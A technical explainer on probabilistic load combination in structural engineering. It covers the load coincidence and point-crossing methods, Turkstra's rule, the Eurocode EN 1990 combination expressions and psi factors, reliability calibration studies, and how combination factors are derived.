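Pearce and Wen subtract the coincidences from λ_A and λ_B so that the formula does not count the same pulse twice. Additional loads require more terms, such as one for three loads acting together. The formula treats the three kinds of event as independent, which slightly overstates the risk because a history with a severe pulse of A is also more likely to contain a severe coincidence.

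In the pulse example, high periods of A occur at a rate of 0.02 a year and last one year, and high periods of B occur at a rate of 0.052 a year and last a week. They coincide at a rate of 0.02 × 0.052 × (1 + 1/52), or 0.00106 a year. If the beam fails only at 100 kNm, it fails whenever the two high periods coincide and at no other time, so the probability of failure in 50 years is 1 − exp(−50 × 0.00106), or 5.2%. This is slightly above the 4.9% from the pulse model with fixed periods.

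Larrabee and Cornell (1981), in *Combination of Various Load Processes*, developed the point-crossing method, which counts how often the total load rises through a given level. An engineer needs two descriptions of each load: its point-in-time distribution, with density f(x), and its upcrossing rate ν(x), the average number of times a year that the load rises through level x. The total can rise through level r because A rises while B has some value x, or because B rises while A has some value x. Averaging over x gives

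ν(r) = ∫ ν_A(r − x) f_B(x) dx + ∫ ν_B(r − x) f_A(x) dx

If the total load starts below r, the probability that it exceeds r during a time T is at most T × ν(r), the average number of upward crossings in that time. The average can be larger than the probability because it includes repeat crossings after the beam has already been overloaded. For the pulse example this gives 5.3%, the same upper bound the previous section found by counting how often both loads become high together.

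The method also covers loads that vary smoothly, such as gusting wind, because they have upcrossing rates too. Turkstra's rule needs less information than either method, since it doesn't require knowing how often a load arrives or how long it lasts. The rule therefore cannot correct for how many times the loads could coincide, which depends on both.

### Comparisons with more exact calculations

Pearce and Wen compared the methods for loads that make a structure vibrate, using simple oscillators with natural frequencies of 3, 5 and 10 radians per second and 5% damping. Turkstra's rule always gave values that were too low. Its accuracy depended more on how often the loads occurred and how long they lasted than on the properties of the structure, as the pulse example would suggest.

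They also tested root-sum-square, which takes the square root of the sum of the squared maxima. It was generally conservative for load levels that were fairly likely to be exceeded, but unconservative for rare levels, where most of the risk comes from two loads coinciding. Codes are meant to guard against rare failures, so checking the method only at common load levels would overstate its safety.

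The point-crossing and load coincidence methods agreed at high load levels and for short loads. At low levels and for long loads, the point-crossing method was much more conservative. A load that vibrates for a long time may cross a low level many times during one storm, so the average number of crossings can exceed 1. The load coincidence method first converts the crossings in each storm into a probability, which cannot exceed 1.

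These comparisons used Wen's own method as the standard, although Pearce and Wen supported it with simulations. Li and Chen compared all four methods against simulation for three sets of load parameters, at three load thresholds in each set. The table shows the size of each method's error.

| Load set | Chance of exceeding the threshold | Turkstra's rule | Pulse model | Load coincidence | Point crossing |
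|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 22% | 0.7% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| 1 | 71% | 28% | 3.8% | 15% | 15% |
| 1 | 33% | 15% | 3.2% | 13% | 13% |
| 2 | 70% | 17% | 2.2% | 29% | 29% |
| 2 | 30% | 10% | 0.2% | 52% | 52% |
| 2 | 10% | 3.6% | 0.1% | 29% | 29% |
| 3 | 69% | 10% | 17% | 18% | 16% |
| 3 | 29% | 6.4% | 11% | 19% | 18% |
| 3 | 9% | 2.1% | 3.6% | 8.5% | 8.4% |

The pulse model is the most accurate in the first two sets, but Turkstra's rule beats it in the third. The load coincidence and point-crossing methods give almost identical results, as one would expect since both count the same coincidences of loads, and they have the largest errors in the table. Li and Chen presented these figures to support their own method, whose errors stayed below 4%.

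The table gives little information about design, because the loads exceed even the highest thresholds with a probability of about 9%, more than 20 times the 0.4% for a leading load's design value. The errors of Turkstra's rule shrink towards the rarest threshold in every set, but this trend need not continue for loads that change quickly. In the exponential example above, the rule still underestimated the probability by a factor of six at the design level.

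An error in the load matters less for β than for the load alone, because part of the uncertainty is in the member's strength. But even a small fall in β noticeably raises the failure probability, which would roughly triple, from 7 to 23 in 100,000, if a combination rule lowered β from 3.8 to 3.5.

All these calculations assume that the loads are independent. If they are not, the engineer needs a different version of the rule, such as one of those in *Extensions of Turkstra's rule*.

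### Checking one combination at a time

Turkstra's rule replaces one problem with n checks, and codes require the structure to pass each of them. But the structure has to survive all the load combinations during its life, so its overall failure probability can be higher than the failure probability for any single combination.

Pearce and Wen calculated the effect for a member that carries permanent, floor, wind and earthquake loads. They used the load coincidence method to choose a resistance that gave an overall β of 2.33, which corresponds to a failure probability of 1%. They then calculated β for the same member under separate combinations. In both cases in the table, the floor load is 0.34 times the permanent load and the wind load is 0.5 times the permanent load.

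| Earthquake load relative to permanent load | β with wind | β with earthquake | Failure probability with wind | Failure probability with earthquake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 3.09 | 2.37 | 0.10% | 0.89% |
| 0.34 | 2.70 | 2.50 | 0.35% | 0.62% |

With the stronger earthquake load, the earthquake combination accounts for nearly all of the 1%, and checking it alone would be enough. With the weaker load, the two combinations contribute more equally. An engineer who checked them separately would find a failure probability of at most 0.62% and miss more than a third of the risk. The two probabilities add up to nearly 1%, so the member rarely fails in both ways in the same history.

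The effect is weaker when the resistance is uncertain. Cotoarbă, Mavritsakis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Data Integration and Model Updating in Probabilistic Digital Twins*, used Turkstra's rule for a steel wall that holds back the soil beside a canal. The wall is based on a cross-section of a canal in Utrecht, the Netherlands. Groundwater pushes the wall towards the canal and the canal water pushes back, so the dangerous extremes are a high groundwater level and a low canal level.

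On average, the groundwater stands 0.06 m higher than the canal. If the canal leads, the engineer combines its yearly minimum with the ordinary groundwater level, and the average difference rises to 0.25 m. If the groundwater leads, the engineer combines its yearly maximum with the ordinary canal level, and the average difference is 0.26 m. Full addition of the two extremes would give 0.45 m.

Cotoarbă and colleagues calculated the failure probability for each case and kept the larger one. They describe the result as a lower bound that is usually within a few percent of the true value. The error is smaller than in Pearce and Wen's second row, even though the two cases are almost equally severe, because Pearce and Wen fixed the resistance of their member in advance. The strength of the canal wall instead depends on soil properties, steel strength and corrosion, which are uncertain but the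 same in both cases. A wall weak enough to fail with a low canal would probably also fail with high groundwater, so the two failure probabilities largely overlap.

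## The Eurocode combination factors in use

Under EN 1990, engineers treat each variable load in turn as the leading one, as in Turkstra's rule, but they read the reductions for the other loads from a table. For a routine check, they therefore do not need to know how often a load changes or how long it lasts.

### Expression 6.10

Engineers know the basic formula by its number in the standard, 6.10:

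design load = Σ γ_G G_k + γ_P P + γ_Q,1 Q_k,1 + Σ γ_Q,i ψ0,i Q_k,i

- G_k is the characteristic value of a permanent load, and γ_G is its partial factor.
- P is prestress, the force with which stretched steel cables squeeze some concrete members, and γ_P is its partial factor. An ordinary beam has no prestress.
- Q_k,1 is the characteristic value of the leading variable load, and γ_Q,1 is its partial factor.
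- Q_k,i is the characteristic value of an accompanying load (i = 2, 3 and so on), γ_Q,i is its partial factor and ψ0,i is its combination factor.

The sign Σ means that the engineer includes every load of that kind. Loads can act in different directions, so BSI defines the plus signs as "to be combined with". The engineer usually calculates the bending moment or force that each load causes and adds the results.

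Suppose that a small office beam has characteristic bending moments of 10 kNm from its own weight, 8 kNm from the office load and 5 kNm from wind. The combination factor ψ0 is 0.7 for the office load and 0.6 for wind, and the partial factors are 1.35 and 1.5 as before. With the office load leading, the design moment is

1.35 × 10 + 1.5 × 8 + 1.5 × 0.6 × 5 = 13.5 + 12.0 + 4.5 = 30.0 kNm

With wind leading, it is

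1.35 × 10 + 1.5 × 5 + 1.5 × 0.7 × 8 = 13.5 + 7.5 + 8.4 = 29.4 kNm

The engineer designs for the larger total, 30.0 kNm. Full addition would give 33.0 kNm, so the combination factor lowers the design moment by 9%. For the larger office beam in the earlier examples, expression 6.10 gives 261 kNm, compared with 285 kNm for full addition and 225 kNm without the wind.

### Why each load must lead in turn

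In the worst case, the leading variable load is the one with the largest value of (1 − ψ0) × γ_Q × Q_k, which is not always the largest load. An accompanying load already contributes a share ψ0 of its design value, so making it the leading load adds only the remaining 1 − ψ0. For the small beam, this adds 0.3 × 12.0 = 3.6 kNm for the office load and 0.4 × 7.5 = 3.0 kNm for wind, so the office load leads.

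If the wind moment were 7 kNm instead of 5, the total would be 31.8 kNm with the office load leading and 32.4 kNm with wind leading. The combination with wind leading would govern the design, although wind is still the smaller load.

The mistake is more serious in a warehouse, where ψ0 for the stored goods is 1.0. If the 8 kNm came from stored goods, the beam would need to resist 30.0 kNm with the goods leading and 33.0 kNm with wind leading, the same as adding both loads in full. An engineer who checked only the combination with the larger load leading would underestimate the design moment by 9%.

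The leading load can also differ between members of the same building, and between the ways one member can fail. When a storm lifts a light roof, wind is the leading load and the calculation omits snow. To limit the work, BSI lets engineers include at most two variable loads in each combination for some buildings, depending on their use, form and location.

### Recommended values

The table below lists the ψ factors that BSI recommends for the most common loads on buildings. Each country may set its own values in its national annex, the document that adapts a Eurocode to that country. The factors ψ1 and ψ2 are used in other checks, described later.

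| Load | ψ0 | ψ1 | ψ2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homes and offices | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Shops and places where people gather | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Storage | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Snow in Finland, Iceland, Norway and Sweden, and elsewhere above 1,000 m | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Snow at other sites | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Wind | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Temperature (except fire) | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 |

Storage loads get no reduction because a warehouse can stay nearly full for months or years, so it is likely to be nearly full when a storm hits. Croce, Formichi and Landi, in *Target reliability of alternative fundamental combinations in Eurocode EN1990*, give storage loads a mean of about 0.8 times the characteristic value and a coefficient of variation of 15%, compared with 0.3 times and 142% for housing. A load near the characteristic value is therefore close to normal in a warehouse but unusual in housing.

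The two rows for snow probably reflect the same effect. Snow lies longer in the Nordic countries and the mountains, so a storm is more likely to arrive while the roof is loaded.

### Frequent and quasi-permanent values

EN 1990 defines three reduced values for each variable load:

- The combination value, ψ0 Q_k, is the accompanying load in ultimate limit states. It also serves for serviceability problems that remain after the load has gone, such as a cracked partition.
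- The frequent value, ψ1 Q_k, serves for serviceability problems that disappear with the load, such as a floor that sags under a crowd and then recovers. For buildings, BSI sets it at the level that the load exceeds for 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year.
- The quasi-permanent value, ψ2 Q_k, serves for long-term effects, such as the slow sagging of concrete. A floor load usually exceeds it half of the time. For wind it is generally zero.

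Engineers also use the frequent and quasi-permanent values to check structures for accidents such as fires and vehicle impacts, and the quasi-permanent value to check them for earthquakes. So an engineer who designs for an explosion does not also have to assume a severe storm. For road bridges, BSI defines the frequent value of traffic differently, as the load that recurs once a week on average.

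The combination value is set by the reliability of the combined load, not by a fixed share of time for which it is exceeded. The table shows that an office load exceeds half its characteristic value about 1% of the time, so it must exceed its combination value, 0.7 times the characteristic value, even less often. The partial factor of 1.5 raises the accompanying office load to 1.05 times its characteristic value. Turkstra's rule would use the point-in-time value, which for offices has a median of about 0.3 times the characteristic value. The Eurocode is therefore more cautious, which helps to offset the rule's tendency to underestimate the combined load.

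The checks give very different moments for the small beam. Serviceability checks use partial factors of 1.0, and each row of the table takes as the leading load whichever one gives the largest moment.

| Check | Calculation | Moment |
|---|---|---|
| Strength (6.10) | 1.35 × 10 + 1.5 × 8 + 1.5 × 0.6 × 5 | 30.0 kNm |
| Lasting damage | 10 + 8 + 0.6 × 5 | 21.0 kNm |
| Temporary effects | 10 + 0.5 × 8 + 0 × 5 | 14.0 kNm |
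| Long-term effects | 10 + 0.3 × 8 + 0 × 5 | 12.4 kNm |

In a fire, the beam must carry 14.0 kNm if the country has chosen the frequent value, or 12.4 kNm if it has chosen the quasi-permanent value, plus any forces caused by the heat. Both are less than half the design moment for strength.

### The alternative pair

Expression 6.10 never reduces the permanent load. The standard offers an alternative pair of expressions that does. The engineer calculates both and uses the larger result:

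6.10a: Σ γ_G G_k + γ_P P + γ_Q,1 ψ0,1 Q_k,1 + Σ γ_Q,i ψ0,i Q_k,i

6.10b: Σ ξ γ_G G_k + γ_P P + γ_Q,1 Q_k,1 + Σ γ_Q,i ψ0,i Q_k,i

Expression 6.10a keeps the permanent load at full value and multiplies every variable load, including the largest, by its combination factor. Expression 6.10b keeps one variable load at full value and multiplies the permanent load by a reduction factor ξ, for which BSI recommends 0.85. This lowers the partial factor on the weight from 1.35 to about 1.15. The reasoning is the same as for two variable loads, since a beam is unlikely to be both much heavier than planned and exposed to an extreme storm or crowd.

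For the small beam, 6.10a gives 13.5 + 8.4 + 4.5 = 26.4 kNm and 6.10b gives 11.5 + 12.0 + 4.5 = 28.0 kNm. The engineer designs for 28.0 kNm, which is 7% less than expression 6.10 gives.

A country may also reduce 6.10a to the permanent loads alone. The engineer then compares 1.35 times the weight with the result of 6.10b. The table shows the effect on beams that carry the same office load and wind but have different weights.

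| Moment from own weight | 6.10 | 6.10a and 6.10b | Modified pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 kNm | 19.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| 10 kNm | 30.0 | 28.0 | 28.0 |
| 30 kNm | 57.0 | 53.4 | 50.9 |
| 100 kNm | 151.5 | 147.9 | 135.0 |

In the last row, the modified pair leaves the office load and the wind out of the design moment. With a single floor load, the ordinary pair's largest saving is 10%, which occurs when the load is 45% of the weight. The modified pair's largest saving is 13%, which occurs when the load is 13.5% of the weight.

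When stored goods are the only variable load, the pair 6.10a and 6.10b does not give a lower value than expression 6.10. Croce and colleagues point out that 6.10a is then identical to 6.10, because ψ0 is 1.0 for stored goods. Only the modified pair gives a lower value.

Croce and colleagues examined 24 national annexes and found that 13 countries had chosen expression 6.10, five had chosen the pair 6.10a and 6.10b, five let the designer choose between these two formats, and one had chosen the modified pair. The same beam can therefore need different amounts of steel in two countries, even if both use the same partial factors.

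### Uneven reliability

The main argument for the pair is that expression 6.10 does not give the same safety to heavy and light structures. Boucart and de Chefdebien (2004), in *Discussion on the rules for combination of actions in EN 1990*, calculated the partial factor that each load would need for a reliability index of 3.8. For a load with a normal distribution and a coefficient of variation V, the factor is

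1.05 × (1 + 0.7 × 3.8 × V)

where 1.05 allows for errors in the load model. The weight of a structure, with V = 5%, needs a factor of only 1.19, well below the 1.35 in the code. Wind needs 2.04 and snow between 1.77 and 2.67, well above 1.5. A heavy structure therefore has more safety than it needs, while a light one exposed to wind or snow has less.

They then simulated at least a million values of the total load for each case. With 6.10a and 6.10b, the chance that the load exceeds its design value never rose above the highest chance found with expression 6.10. The pair therefore removes some of the surplus from heavy structures without making the worst case worse. But the comparison covered only the loads and left out how much the strength of different materials varies.

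Boucart and de Chefdebien's paper has a foreword from a working group of the European cement and concrete associations, whose members would benefit from lower design loads for heavy structures. The paper's calculation still holds for a weight that varies by 5%, but the paper gives a variation of 10% for partitions and other non-structural parts, which raises the required factor to 1.33 and almost eliminates the surplus.

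Köhler, Hingorani and Sørensen (2023), in *Reliability Level of the Second Generation of the Eurocodes*, designed members for 810 cases, covering steel, concrete, timber, masonry, aluminium and foundations under various mixtures of load. They calculated the reliability index β over 50 years for each case and gave more weight to the common types of structure.

| Format | Average β | Failures per 100,000 at that β | Standard deviation of β |
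|---|---|---|---|
| 6.10 | 3.74 | about 9 | 0.46 |
| 6.10a and 6.10b | 3.51 | about 22 | 0.39 |
| Modified pair | 3.48 | about 25 | 0.37 |

Expression 6.10 comes closest on average to the target β of 3.8 but has the widest scatter, with values from 2.4 to 4.5, or failure probabilities from about 8 in 1,000 to 3 in a million. The other two formats give more uniform reliability, mostly by lowering it for members that had more than they needed. The gain in uniformity is small compared with the loss of reliability, since the standard deviation of β falls by about a fifth while the failure probability at the average β more than doubles.

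The scatter fell much more when Köhler and colleagues kept the format of expression 6.10 but gave wind, snow and floor loads separate partial factors, which reduced the standard deviation to 0.24. Most of the scatter therefore comes from using a single factor of 1.5 for loads that vary by very different amounts, and the choice of combination format matters less. *Reliability levels obtained by Eurocode partial factor design* recommends slightly higher factors for wind and snow, and a lower one for the weight of materials that vary little.

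Croce and colleagues are more critical of the alternatives to expression 6.10. They calculated the reliability index β for steel and reinforced concrete members in homes, shops and warehouses, with floor loads up to twice the permanent load. Expression 6.10 generally met the target. The pair 6.10a and 6.10b fell short in some cases, especially where material strength varied a lot, and the modified pair often gave unacceptably low values for massive structures. They see only an economic case for the modified pair.

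The two studies seem to disagree about heavy structures, probably in part because they assumed different variability in weight. Croce and colleagues assumed a coefficient of variation of 10% for all permanent loads. Köhler and colleagues used 5% for the weight of concrete members and 2.5% for steel, which makes a factor of 1.35 appear more conservative.

Croce and colleagues also argue that a heavy structure should be safer because it is close to its design load all its life, whereas a light one needs its full strength only in rare storms. But the target of 3.8 applies to failure at any time in 50 years, so it already takes the duration of the load into account.

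Results for individual countries are similar. *Reliability of structural members designed with the Eurocodes NDPs*, by Markova, Sousa and colleagues for the JRC, examines the nationally determined parameters (NDPs) chosen by 20 countries. Most members under common floor loads reached the target reliability. Timber members in theatres, sports halls and concert halls were among those that needed further study, especially when designed with expressions 6.10a and 6.10b.

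There are two reasons not to read too much into the shortfalls. One is that wind and snow maps in several countries give higher values than the statistics would. Formichi, Landi and Croce (2025), in *A consistent approach to the calibration of partial factors*, found that designs meet the target once the calculation includes this hidden margin. The other is that Köhler and colleagues know of no evidence, after about 20 years of use, that any of the three formats has led to more failures.

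These studies provide much less evidence on whether the values of ψ0 are right for two variable loads. Köhler and colleagues included only one variable load in each case, so ψ0 affected their results only through 6.10a. Croce and colleagues calculated β for a two-storey steel frame under weight, floor load and wind, designed with expression 6.10. β depended heavily on the distribution they assumed for wind speed, and fell considerably when they raised the coefficient of variation of the wind from 10% to 20%.

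### The second generation

The second generation of the Eurocodes divides EN 1990 into two parts, EN 1990-1:2023 for new structures and EN 1990-2 for existing ones. The three combination formats remain, and countries still choose among them. Expression 6.10 becomes 8.12, the pair 6.10a and 6.10b becomes 8.13, and the modified pair becomes 8.14.

The larger changes concern which loads engineers treat as one. Formichi (2025), in *The Second Generation Eurocodes*, explains the single-source principle, under which loads that rise and fall together share a single partial factor. The 2002 text included this principle, but the new text states it more fully. The principle typically applies to the weight of all parts of a structure, and engineers may also apply it to wind or snow on different parts of a building.

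The principle can be unsafe when one part of a load relieves another. Formichi gives the example of a beam that extends past one of its supports by 0.6 times its span. The weight of the overhang reduces the bending in the middle of the span. With a factor of 1.35 on the whole weight, the design moment there is 0.047 × g × a², where g is the weight per metre and a is the span. If the factor on the overhang is reduced to 1.00, the moment is 0.079 × g × a², 68% higher. Formichi therefore advises engineers to use judgement. The principle does not apply to checks of whether a structure could tip over or lift off its supports.

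For those checks, the 2002 text multiplied the weight that tips the structure by 1.10 and the weight that holds it down by 0.90. The new text uses 1.35 and 1.15, together with a second check in which both factors are 1.0. The helpful load can have a factor above 1 because the ratio between the two factors matters more than their size. Formichi applies both versions to a beam with an overhang of 0.71 times its span. Under the old factors, the beam needs an anchor at its far support once the variable load on the overhang exceeds 47% of the beam's weight per metre. Under the new ones, the limit is 63%, so the new rule is less strict in this case.

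The new text also increases the number of consequence classes, which rank structures by how serious a failure would be, from three to five. It includes a factor k_F for these classes in the table of partial factors. In the 2002 text, the corresponding factor was 0.9 for the lowest class, 1.0 for the middle one and 1.1 for the highest. In a concert hall, the factor of 1.1 would raise the small beam's design moment from 30.0 to 33.0 kNm, the same increase as full addition would give. BSI normally prefers other measures for the highest class, such as stricter supervision and inspection.

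CEN/TC 250, the European committee responsible for the Eurocodes, set deadlines of 30 September 2027 for publishing the second generation and 30 March 2028 for withdrawing the first. The Irish standards body, NSAI (2026), plans to publish all the parts together by the end of March 2027. According to Standard Norway's *Next generation Eurocodes (second-generation)*, Norway has chosen the beginning of 2028 and will withdraw the old set at the same time. The national annexes, also due by September 2027, will determine which of the three formats engineers in each country must use.

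## How the value of a combination factor is derived

The Eurocode factors of 0.5 to 0.7 for wind, snow and office loads come mainly from building tradition, as the partial factors do, according to Annex C of BSI's *BS EN 1990:2002+A1:2005* (2005), the amended British edition of EN 1990. The annex also gives a formula that derives ψ0 from a target reliability and how the loads vary in time. Engineers can use it to check whether the traditional values are reasonable.

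A combination factor is meant to keep a member roughly as safe under several variable loads as under one. *Probabilistic models for live loads in buildings*, a Brazilian study of floor loads, states that the probability of exceeding the combined effect should be "somewhat equivalent" to the probability for a single variable load.

### The assumptions behind the formula

The formula covers two variable loads and makes the four assumptions of the Ferry Borges–Castanheta pulse model, which are independent loads, fixed basic periods, a constant load within each period and no correlation between periods. It also assumes that both loads are ergodic processes, which means that one long record of a load has the same statistics as many separate records. This rules out long-term drift in the loads, although real climates do drift. In *Codification and load combination factors*, Köhler and Sørensen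 (2024) found a rather evident drift in snow loads simulated from Norwegian weather data. For Denmark, they report that climate scenarios lower the characteristic snow load by about 30% and make snow more variable, while the characteristic wind load changes by up to 10% in either direction. They conclude that ψ0 may need adjusting.

### The margin for the accompanying load

The sensitivity factor of 0.7 gives a leading load a 0.4% chance of exceeding its design value in 50 years. For an accompanying load, BSI multiplies the 0.7 by a further 0.4, which gives 0.28. The chance of exceeding the design value in 50 years then rises to Φ(−0.28 × 3.8), or 14%. (A note in the annex rounds this to 10%.)

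The 0.4 comes from the way independent uncertainties add up. If two independent loads are both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 kNm, their sum has a standard deviation of √(10² + 10²) = 14.1 kNm. A design total 2.66 (0.7 × 3.8) standard deviations above the mean needs a margin of 37.6 kNm. The leading load takes its full margin of 26.6 kNm, which leaves 11.0 kNm for the accompanying load, or 41% of the margin it would need if it were leading.

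The same calculation works for any number of equally uncertain loads. Caprani and Khan quote a rule from a 1982 textbook by Thoft-Christensen and Baker, in which the load ranked i gets √i − √(i−1) of the full margin. This fraction is 1 for the leading load, 0.41 for the second and 0.32 for the third.

The fixed value of 0.4 also works when the loads are unequal. If the accompanying load in the example had a standard deviation of only 5 kNm, the total would need a margin of 29.7 kNm, and the rule would give 31.9 kNm. The rule gives too small a margin only when the two loads are almost equally uncertain, and then by at most 1%.

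### The general expression

The full formula in Annex C is

ψ0 = F⁻¹[Φ(0.4β′)^N1] / F⁻¹[Φ(0.7β)]

with

β′ = −Φ⁻¹[Φ(−0.7β) / N1]

F is the distribution of the accompanying load's maximum over the reference period, and F⁻¹(p) is the value that this maximum stays below with probability p. N1 is the number of basic periods of the slower load in the reference period. If the slower load changes once a year and the reference period is 50 years, N1 is 50.

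The denominator is the design value that the load would have if it were leading. The numerator is its design value as an accompanying load, and takes more steps:

1. The chance that a leading load exceeds its design value, Φ(−0.7β), applies to the whole reference period. Dividing it by N1 gives the chance for a single basic period, and β′ is the corresponding number of standard deviations.
2. Multiplying β′ by 0.4 gives the smaller margin of the accompanying load.
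3. Raising Φ(0.4β′) to the power N1 converts the probability for one basic period back into a probability for the whole reference period, because F describes the maximum over that whole period.

In this edition of the standard, the denominator of the general expression also contains the power N1. This appears to be a misprint, because F already covers the whole reference period and the annex's approximation for large N1 leaves the power out.

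### Two reductions in one factor

Suppose that β is 3.8 and that the 50-year maximum of the accompanying load follows a Gumbel distribution with a coefficient of variation V of 0.2. For such a load, the value that the maximum stays below with probability p is

mean × [1 − 0.78V × (0.58 + ln(−ln p))]

The denominator has p = Φ(2.66) = 0.9961, which gives 1.77 times the mean.

If N1 is 1, the slower load keeps one value for all 50 years. β′ is then 2.66, and the numerator, evaluated at p = Φ(1.06) = 0.856, is 1.20 times the mean. ψ0 is therefore 1.20/1.77, or 0.68.

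In this case, the slower load keeps one value for the whole 50 years, so the faster load always reaches its 50-year maximum while that value is acting. The reduction from 1 to 0.68 therefore comes only from the independence of the two loads. A very high value of the slower load does not make the faster load's maximum any more likely to be far above its mean.

If N1 is 50, the slower load takes a new value every year. The calculation then runs as follows:

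- Φ(−2.66)/50 = 0.000078, so β′ = 3.78.
- 0.4 × 3.78 = 1.51, and Φ(1.51) = 0.935.
- Raising this to the power 50 gives 0.034.
- The corresponding load is 0.72 times the mean, so ψ0 = 0.72/1.77 = 0.41.

The further fall from 0.68 to 0.41 comes from the repeated changes. The slower load is extreme in perhaps one of the 50 years, and the faster load only has to be high in that year. The faster load's design value now has a 6.5% chance of being exceeded in any one year, so the beam will experience a load above it about once every 15 years.

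The reduction for repeated changes has an effect only in combination with the reduction for independence. Without the multiplier of 0.4, the probability p in the numerator would be Φ(β′)^N1, which is almost exactly Φ(0.7β), so ψ0 would be almost exactly 1 for any N1.

Annex C also gives shorter approximations. For a normally distributed load,

ψ0 ≈ [1 + (0.28β − 0.7 ln N1)V] / [1 + 0.7βV]

and for a Gumbel load,

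ψ0 ≈ [1 − 0.78V(0.58 + ln(−ln Φ(0.28β)) + ln N1)] / [1 − 0.78V(0.58 + ln(−ln Φ(0.7β)))]

The table compares them for β = 3.8 and V = 0.2. The last column gives the ψ0 at which the combined load has the intended 0.4% probability of exceeding its design value. It was calculated directly with the pulse model for two loads that have the same Gumbel distribution.

| Basic period of the slower load | N1 | General expression | Gumbel approximation | Normal approximation | Pulse model, two equal loads |
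|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 1 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| 10 years | 5 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| 5 years | 10 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| 1 year | 50 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.39 |

The general expression is within 0.02 of the direct calculation in every row. The Gumbel approximation is too low when the slower load changes often, because it uses 0.28β instead of 0.4β′ and so leaves out the increase in β′. For N1 = 50, it would make the design total for two equal loads about 4% too small. The normal approximation gives higher factors because a normal distribution has a thinner tail, which lowers the design value of the leading load more than that of the accompanying load.

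### Comparison with the values in the code

The code's values of 0.5 to 0.7 match a slower load that changes every five years or more, which is reasonable for wind that accompanies an office load. If the furniture and people on a floor change about every ten years, N1 is 5 and the formula gives 0.57, close to the code's 0.6.

For snow combined with wind, the formula gives 0.41 or less, because snow lies for weeks or months and its amount changes at least every year. The code's values are higher, at 0.5 for snow at most sites and 0.6 for wind. The code uses the same ψ0 for wind whatever load it is combined with, so the value has to be high enough for wind combined with a slowly changing floor load.

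The result also depends strongly on the coefficient of variation, V. For N1 = 1, the formula gives 0.79 if V is 0.1 and 0.55 if V is 0.4. For N1 = 50, it gives 0.62 and 0.17. As V approaches zero, ψ0 approaches 1, which fits the factor of 1.0 for stored goods, whose load varies little.

V must be the coefficient of variation of the maximum over the reference period, not over one year. If the yearly maximum of a wind load has a coefficient of variation of 40%, the 50-year maximum has one of only 18%. The correct ψ0 for N1 = 50 is then 0.44, and entering 40% by mistake would give 0.17.

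### Calibration through the design point

Annex C uses the same sensitivity factors for every structure. A more exact method is to calculate the design point of a particular member and take the factors from it.

Caprani and Khan show this for a member with the margin

g = zR − (0.4G + 0.6Q + 0.3W)

where R is the strength, G the permanent load, Q the floor load and W the wind load. Each has a mean of 1, and the number z sets how strong the member is. The yearly maxima of Q and W follow Gumbel distributions with coefficients of variation of 20% and 40%.

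The calculation uses Turkstra's rule, which gives two load cases, one with the floor load leading and one with wind leading. For each case, the engineer adjusts z until β reaches a target of 4.3 and then finds the design point.

| | Floor load | Wind load |
|---|---|---|
| Characteristic value | 1.52 | 2.04 |
| Design point when leading | 1.62 | 2.25 |
| Design point when accompanying | 1.51 | 2.02 |
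| Partial factor | 1.07 | 1.10 |
| ψ0 | 0.93 | 0.90 |

The partial factor is the leading design value divided by the characteristic value, and ψ0 is the accompanying design value divided by the leading one. A member designed with these factors has a β of 4.31 when the floor load leads and 4.30 when wind leads, so the calibration works.

The factors of 0.93 and 0.90 are much higher than those in the Eurocodes for two reasons. Each load in the example takes only two independent values a year, so its point-in-time value is not far below its yearly maximum. The design point also divides the margin equally between the loads, with a sensitivity factor of 0.54 for each, whereas Annex C puts most of the margin on the leading load.

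For the same member, factors of 0.7 and 0.29 (close to the annex's 0.28) give partial factors of 1.28 for the floor load and 1.42 for wind, with ψ0 values of 0.64 and 0.52. But the total design effect of the two variable loads is 1.62, almost the same as the 1.58 from the design point. A value of ψ0 is therefore only meaningful together with its partial factors. A committee that copied a ψ0 of 0.5 from one code into another with lower partial factors could make its structures unsafe.

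Caprani and Khan drop the fixed sensitivity factors because they gave a β of only 3.7 for this member, well below the target of 4.3. The shortfall appears to come from the strength, not the loads. Their z of 2.65 is about what the calculation gives if the strength is entered at its characteristic value with no partial factor. With the usual sensitivity factor of 0.8 for strength, z would be about 3.5, more than the 3.05 needed to meet the target.

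### Conflicting factors for three or more loads

With two variable loads, each load accompanies only one other, so the calculation produces one ψ0 for each. With three, each load can accompany either of the other two, and its design value depends on which one leads. The calculation then produces six values, but a code gives only one per load, or three in total. With four loads, the calculation produces twelve values and the code gives four.

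Caprani and Khan add a third variable load to their example and raise the target β to 4.8. The three loads have weights of 0.6, 0.35 and 0.25 in the margin and coefficients of variation of 20%, 30% and 40%.

| | Load 1 leading | Load 2 leading | Load 3 leading | Largest value | Closed-form solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ψ0 for load 1 | – | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| ψ0 for load 2 | 0.73 | – | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
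| ψ0 for load 3 | 0.86 | 0.95 | – | 0.95 | 0.73 |

The simple remedy, which Caprani and Khan presume to be past practice, is to take the largest value for each load. This is safe but wasteful, because no load case needs all the largest values together. The member's β values for the three cases are then 5.00, 5.07 and 5.15, all above the target of 4.8.

Their own solution finds one set of factors that satisfies all the load cases together:

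ψ_j = 1 − [(sum of all γ_i S_i) − (φR − γ_G G)] / [(n − 1) γ_j S_j]

Here n is the number of variable loads, γ_i S_i is the design value of load i when it is the leading load, φR is the design strength and γ_G G is the design value of the permanent load.

The expression in square brackets at the top is the amount by which the full sum of the variable loads would exceed the strength available for them. In the example, the full sum is 2.19 and the available strength is 1.94, so the excess is 0.25. Each case has two accompanying loads, so each must be reduced by half the excess, or 0.126. This reduction leaves 89% of load 1, which has a design value of 1.12, and 73% of load 3, which has a design value of 0.47.

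| | Required z | β with load 1, 2 and 3 leading | Root mean square error of β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest value for each load | 3.67 | 5.00, 5.07, 5.15 | 0.28 |
| Closed-form solution | 3.50 | 4.80, 4.86, 4.94 | 0.09 |

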